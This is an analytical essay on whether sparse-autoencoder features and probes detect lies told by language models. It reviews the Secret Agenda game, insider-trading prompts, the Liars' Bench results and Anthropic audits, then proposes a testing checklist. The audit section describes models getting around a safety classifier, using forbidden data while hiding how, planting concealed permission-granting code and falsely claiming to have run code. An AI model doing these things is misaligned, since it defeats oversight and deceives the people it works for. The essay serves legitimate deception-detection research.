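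4. A feature can therefore fit its label and still be inactive while the model lies.

The first premise follows from how labelling works. The second is plausible, but no one appears to have published a count of what such texts contain. Novels include many spoken lies that a reader can recognise from earlier events, and a feature's top texts may include some of them.

The third premise holds better for a model's final answer than for the reasoning it writes beforehand. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planning a false statement in a game: "since the system can't verify, you can lie". A feature for deception would probably respond to that sentence, but a search for the word "lie" would also find it.

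The conclusion is only that such a feature may miss lies. Whether it does depends on how the model represents them.

### One direction for describing and doing

A model might use the same direction when it describes a lie and when it tells one. To continue a story about a swindler, it needs information about what is true, what the victim believes and how the two differ, and it would need much the same information to mislead a user. If one direction represents this information in both cases, a feature labelled from descriptions of lies would also respond to the model's own lies.

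To show this, a researcher could choose a feature using only third-person descriptions of lies, then test it on first-person lies that never mention deception. The words must be the same in the true and false versions. One version of DeLeeuw and colleagues' game has two teams, the Snails and the Slugs, which makes a balanced comparison possible:

| Team the model belongs to | "I am a Snail" | "I am a Slug" |
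|---|---|---|
| Snails | true | lie |
| Slugs | lie | true |

Each sentence appears once as a truth and once as a lie, and each team appears once with a truth and once with a lie, so neither a feature for the word "Slug" nor a feature for belonging to the Slugs can separate the lies from the truths. A feature that does separate them might be responding to contradiction in general rather than deception, so the test should include contradictions that don't mislead anyone, such as an obvious slip.

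Steering could add causal evidence. If suppressing the feature made the model both worse at describing lies and less likely to tell them, without harming its other abilities, a direction shared by the two would be a good explanation. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether suppression reduces lying, but they didn't compare that effect with the effects on describing lies and on other abilities.

### The Secret Agenda game

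DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted their game from Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. They gave each model an invented transcript of the first five rounds and let it speak in the sixth. In the main version, the model is secretly the Fascist Leader and wins immediately if the other players elect it president. Two of those players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon a liar.

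All 38 models lied at least once, but a model can do that without lying often. One that lied only a tenth of the time would have about a 65 percent chance of lying at least once in ten trials. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and acknowledge that most of these samples are too small for statistical conclusions. The lowest rate they report is 2 lies in 10 trials, for Grok 3.

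They then examined features in Google's Gemma 2, using a public SAE with about 16,000 features and searching its labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four of the features they found stayed inactive in most of the lies:

- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. That label fits the topic of a game about hidden roles, so the feature's activity doesn't show that it detects lying.

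The result is what we would expect from the argument from labels, but the evidence is limited. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no activation rates and no comparison with honest speeches. They also describe the features for betrayal and political falsehoods as "consistently flagged" in an appendix, which could mean that the features were active or only that the keyword search kept finding them.

It is also unclear which tokens they checked. The main prompt introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and has a rule about lying. A feature for the word or topic of deception should activate on that text, even if it does not activate on the model's speech. Gemma received a shortened prompt that may have lacked these passages. If the prompt kept them and the features were inactive there too, the labels were wrong even as descriptions of a topic.

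DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran Gemma on examples from an earlier study by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker and hid its use of inside information. Gemma was reading GPT-4's lies, not telling its own, so these examples can't show which features are active when Gemma lies.

The game makes it hard to distinguish a character's lie from the model's own. The model is prompted to play "ruthlessly to win" with simulated players, so a false claim about one's team is a legitimate move, like a bluff in poker. A feature that tracks real attempts to mislead a user might correctly stay inactive. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that the instruction prevents them from drawing conclusions about spontaneous deception.

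### Steering more than 100 features

For the steering experiments, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, the Snails and Slugs version of the game, and a dashboard from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. They chose more than 100 features by hand, including some with labels related to deception, identity and concealment. The dashboard let them set each feature from −1 (suppressed) to +1 (maximum).

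The model led the Slugs but kept claiming to be a Snail. Setting a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme didn't stop the lie. Adjusting a feature for bananas, by contrast, had the effect its label suggests and kept the model from mentioning them.

There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes stopped the lying, but the output became barely coherent. Raising a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" to its maximum produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. A feature for people who fall for a trick could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Someone looking for a way to control lying would have been unlikely to start with either of the last two features, judging by their labels.

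The failures are weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. If a feature is inactive while the model lies, suppressing it may change little, so this test partly repeats the finding that such features are inactive. The prompt also strongly favoured lying, and several features may contribute to the same answer. Still, the experiment shows that a user couldn't turn off lying in this game by searching for "deception" and suppressing the features that came up.

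### What the insider-trading features tracked

In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked for any features that separated two kinds of response. They wrote 149 prompts based on the stockbroker scenario and sorted a Llama 70B model's responses into three groups: those that made the trade, those that found the trade but didn't make it, and all others, the largest group, which they called refusals. They then ranked SAE features by the difference between their average values for trades and for refusals.

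The two groups formed visibly separate clusters with SAEs for both 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but their groups differ in whether the model traded. That doesn't establish whether it was deceptive, because a broker can make an illegal trade and admit it, or make none and lie about something else.

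The labels of the top features for the smaller model are mostly about finance:

- "Quantity fields in structured data"
- "Securities market regulation"
- "Financial trading transactions"
- "Trade execution code patterns"

A response that places an order probably contains a quantity and a trading command, while a refusal probably doesn't. Features for quantities or trading commands would therefore separate the two groups even if every response were honest. A better test would use only responses that made the trade, and compare those that told the manager about the inside information with those that hid it.

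### SAE features against dense probes

Even if no single feature tracks lying, a classifier could combine several. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with dense probes, which use the full activation instead. It tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results.

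Peng and colleagues explain this by noting that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This explanation is incomplete, because an encoder can discard information and still make the rest easier for a simple classifier to use. But any such benefit was too small or too rare to matter in these tests.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a test closer to safety monitoring. The team trained probes on about 4,000 requests to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose, then tested them on 3,850 others from different collections.

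The data included requests that looked harmful but weren't. Some training prompts asked the model to count the words in a harmful request, not to carry it out. Prompts in the new collections asked the model to repeat such a request in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. Other prompts wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, a text meant to get around the model's safety training.

Smith and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The dense probe scored about 0.999 on the new collections. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit the training data but did noticeably worse than the dense probe on the new collections.

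The SAE had also lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction, it scored only 0.002 lower than the dense probe on familiar kinds of requests, but 0.048 lower on the new collections. Training the SAE further on conversations improved the sparse probes but closed only about half the gap.

They considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed the right ones. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns as cleanly as useful ones, so a probe that uses only a few features can still use the wrong ones. One of the best features turned out to respond to question marks, which separated the two classes because only the harmless requests contained questions. They then removed this difference, which had probably helped the dense probe too. The SAE was therefore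 useful for checking the dataset even though it was worse at the task.

Goodfire argues that most comparisons may underestimate how well SAEs work in practice, because they use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. Its example is detecting personal information. The objection is reasonable for many benchmarks, but Smith and colleagues tested on unfamiliar data, and the SAE probes' disadvantage was larger there.

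Harmful intent is also easier to detect than lying. A careful reader can usually tell from a request whether it is harmful, but "I don't know how to do that" looks the same whether it is true or false. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, also found that dense probes detect deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes do.

### Two weak lie detectors

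A newer comparison found a smaller difference. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models. All the probes used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, either its full activations or the 131,072 features of an SAE. These are the AUROC scores of the simplest probe, with an estimated ceiling for each dataset:

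| What the lies are about | Dense | SAE | Dense, ceiling | SAE, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The user's gender, which the model must keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether the model knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

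Moustafa and colleagues correctly conclude that SAE features perform about as well as dense activations, or slightly worse, but the scores are similar because both do no better than chance. Across all six kinds of probe and the four datasets, excluding the ceiling, the average was 0.50 for dense activations and 0.49 for SAE features.

To estimate the ceilings, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a probe on the resulting activations for half of each dataset. On the other half, dense activations and SAE features scored almost the same, and well above chance, so the SAE had kept most of the information the probe used. But a probe trained on the same kind of lie it is tested on may rely on details specific to that dataset, so a high ceiling doesn't show that the model has a general representation of lying.

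Moustafa and colleagues also don't specify whether Gemma 2 27B wrote the responses or only processed text from other models. If other models wrote them, the scores would show how well the probes recognise lies in text that Gemma didn't write.

### Why lie detectors are hard to evaluate

A false answer is a lie only if the model has the correct information, so researchers need separate evidence that it does. In the gender dataset, for example, a response counts as a lie if it denies knowledge of the user's gender but a parallel test shows that the model has this information. If that test is unreliable, so are the labels, and a detector can be marked wrong when it classifies a response correctly.

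A detector can also learn something that accompanies lies in one dataset and truths in another. In Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, the same simple probe scored 0.84 on lies about the model itself but 0.13 on lies about hazardous knowledge. A score of 0.13 means the probe ranks the honest answer as more deceptive 87 percent of the time. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may instead track something like caution, since the lies in the hazardous-knowledge dataset are denials, which may resemble ordinary refusals, while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge.

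The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. On the hazardous multiple-choice questions, the Mistral probe scored 0.64 about a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 about two thirds of the way through. Someone who tried both layers and reported only the better score would appear to have a working detector.

Results from one scenario may not carry over to another either. Asking the model whether its last response was deceptive worked almost perfectly in an earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. But when Moustafa and colleagues trained the probe on one set of lies and tested it on others, it scored between 0.43 and 0.58 with Gemma's dense activations.

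A detector with a good AUROC score may still not be useful in practice, where most responses are presumably honest. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90 percent of the lies while flagging 1 percent of honest responses. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag 90 lies and 999 honest responses, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct. Moustafa and colleagues leave the question of acceptable false-alarm rates to later work.

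### Concealment in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's audits provide the best evidence that features can help people find concealment. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers had trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through a version of the model. They used an automated process that wrote pairs of texts with and without a concept, such as deception, and identified the matching features from those pairs, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues picked features by searching the labels.

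They sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where one of these features reached the top 1 percent of its usual range. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. People reviewed the most concerning of the rest.

This filter was needed because the features respond to topics and fictional characters as well as to the model's own conduct. The threshold also produces many flags by design. If 50 features were independent, about 40 percent of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one of them. The features therefore narrowed the search, and later steps had to pick out the cases that involved the model's own conduct.

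In one case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model accepted that the block was justified, then wrote a script that left room for the setting and told the user in a comment to add it later. The classifier caught this attempt too, without using the SAE. While the model wrote its plan for the workaround, SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active, although the text mentioned none of these. This is good evidence against such features responding only to discussions of deception, but the first block was earlier in the same transcript, and the features may partly have reflected it. Anthropic interprets the features as signs that the model represented the workaround as a way around a check, but not as signs that the model represented the workaround as wrong.

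In another case, the model was instructed not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing how it found it, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning features were active while it wrote the search. Features for cheating and privileged information became active when the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model chose the interval.

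The task's topic stayed the same throughout the transcript, so it can't easily explain this change. However, the model had written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a person reading its reasoning could have noticed the plan. In a third case, the model wrote self-deleting code that gave it forbidden permissions. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the deletion, while features for manipulation and concealment were active. Here too the text contained a clue, because the model had called its approach "sneaky".

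These are selected cases from early versions of the model, and Anthropic reports that it hasn't seen such cover-ups in the final version. The audits show that features can point people to concealment, but Anthropic doesn't report how often features miss it or how they compare with a dense probe or a language model that reads the transcripts.

Anthropic's steering results also make DeLeeuw and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it search less, often because it refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also made it search less, because it did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and its negative associations. If so, strengthening or suppressing a "deception" feature may not change the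 amount of lying in the direction its label suggests.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. Anthropic did some of each, starting from a list of concepts and adding features its researchers had noticed in individual transcripts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more recent audit that relies on a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. In one conversation, an early version of the model had no way to run code but reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The tool's explanation for those tokens included the statement that the model "never actually ran it". This suggests that the activations contained information that the claim was false, but not that an SAE has a feature for it. Anthropic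 had warned in April that a similar tool can invent details.

### A checklist for deception features

Linguists test for word senses and idioms by changing one thing at a time, and the same approach works for a feature that supposedly tracks a model's own lies. The researcher should choose the feature and its threshold on one set of texts and run the tests on another. Running the same tests on a dense probe also helps, because a test that every detector fails may itself be faulty.

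1. **The word without the act.** Ask the model for an honest account of a famous fraud, or insert words such as "lied" and "deception" into honest answers, as in token injection. The feature should stay inactive. Smith and colleagues' harmless rewrites are a good pattern to follow, because they keep the suspicious text and change only what the user wants.

2. **The act without the word.** Compare "All the tests passed" when the model ran the tests and they passed with the same sentence when it ran none. Nothing in the prompt should mention lying, secrecy or rules. The feature should be active only on the false report. High activity on a collection of lies means little without the matching truths.

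3. **Paraphrase.** Reword the false report, for example as "Everything came back clean", and have people confirm that each version still misleads. The feature should stay active. Lies by omission need a separate test, since a feature for false statements could pass every paraphrase and still miss a model that leaves out the one test that failed.

4. **Another language.** Translate both the true and the false reports. Peng and colleagues reproduce an encouraging example from another subject, a feature for the Byzantine Empire that also responds to French and Spanish phrases for the Eastern Roman Empire. If a deception feature becomes inactive after translation, the researcher should check whether the SAE reconstructs that language well and whether another feature has taken over.

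5. **Fiction against first person.** Have a character in a story say the false sentence at the user's request, then compare this with the model's own report to a user. The feature should be active only on the report. Bluffs in games and other role-play belong in a separate group, because it isn't obvious that anyone is being misled. This distinction matters in real audits, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". A feature that is active on both can still help an auditor who is willing to sort out the stories, but its label should mention fiction.
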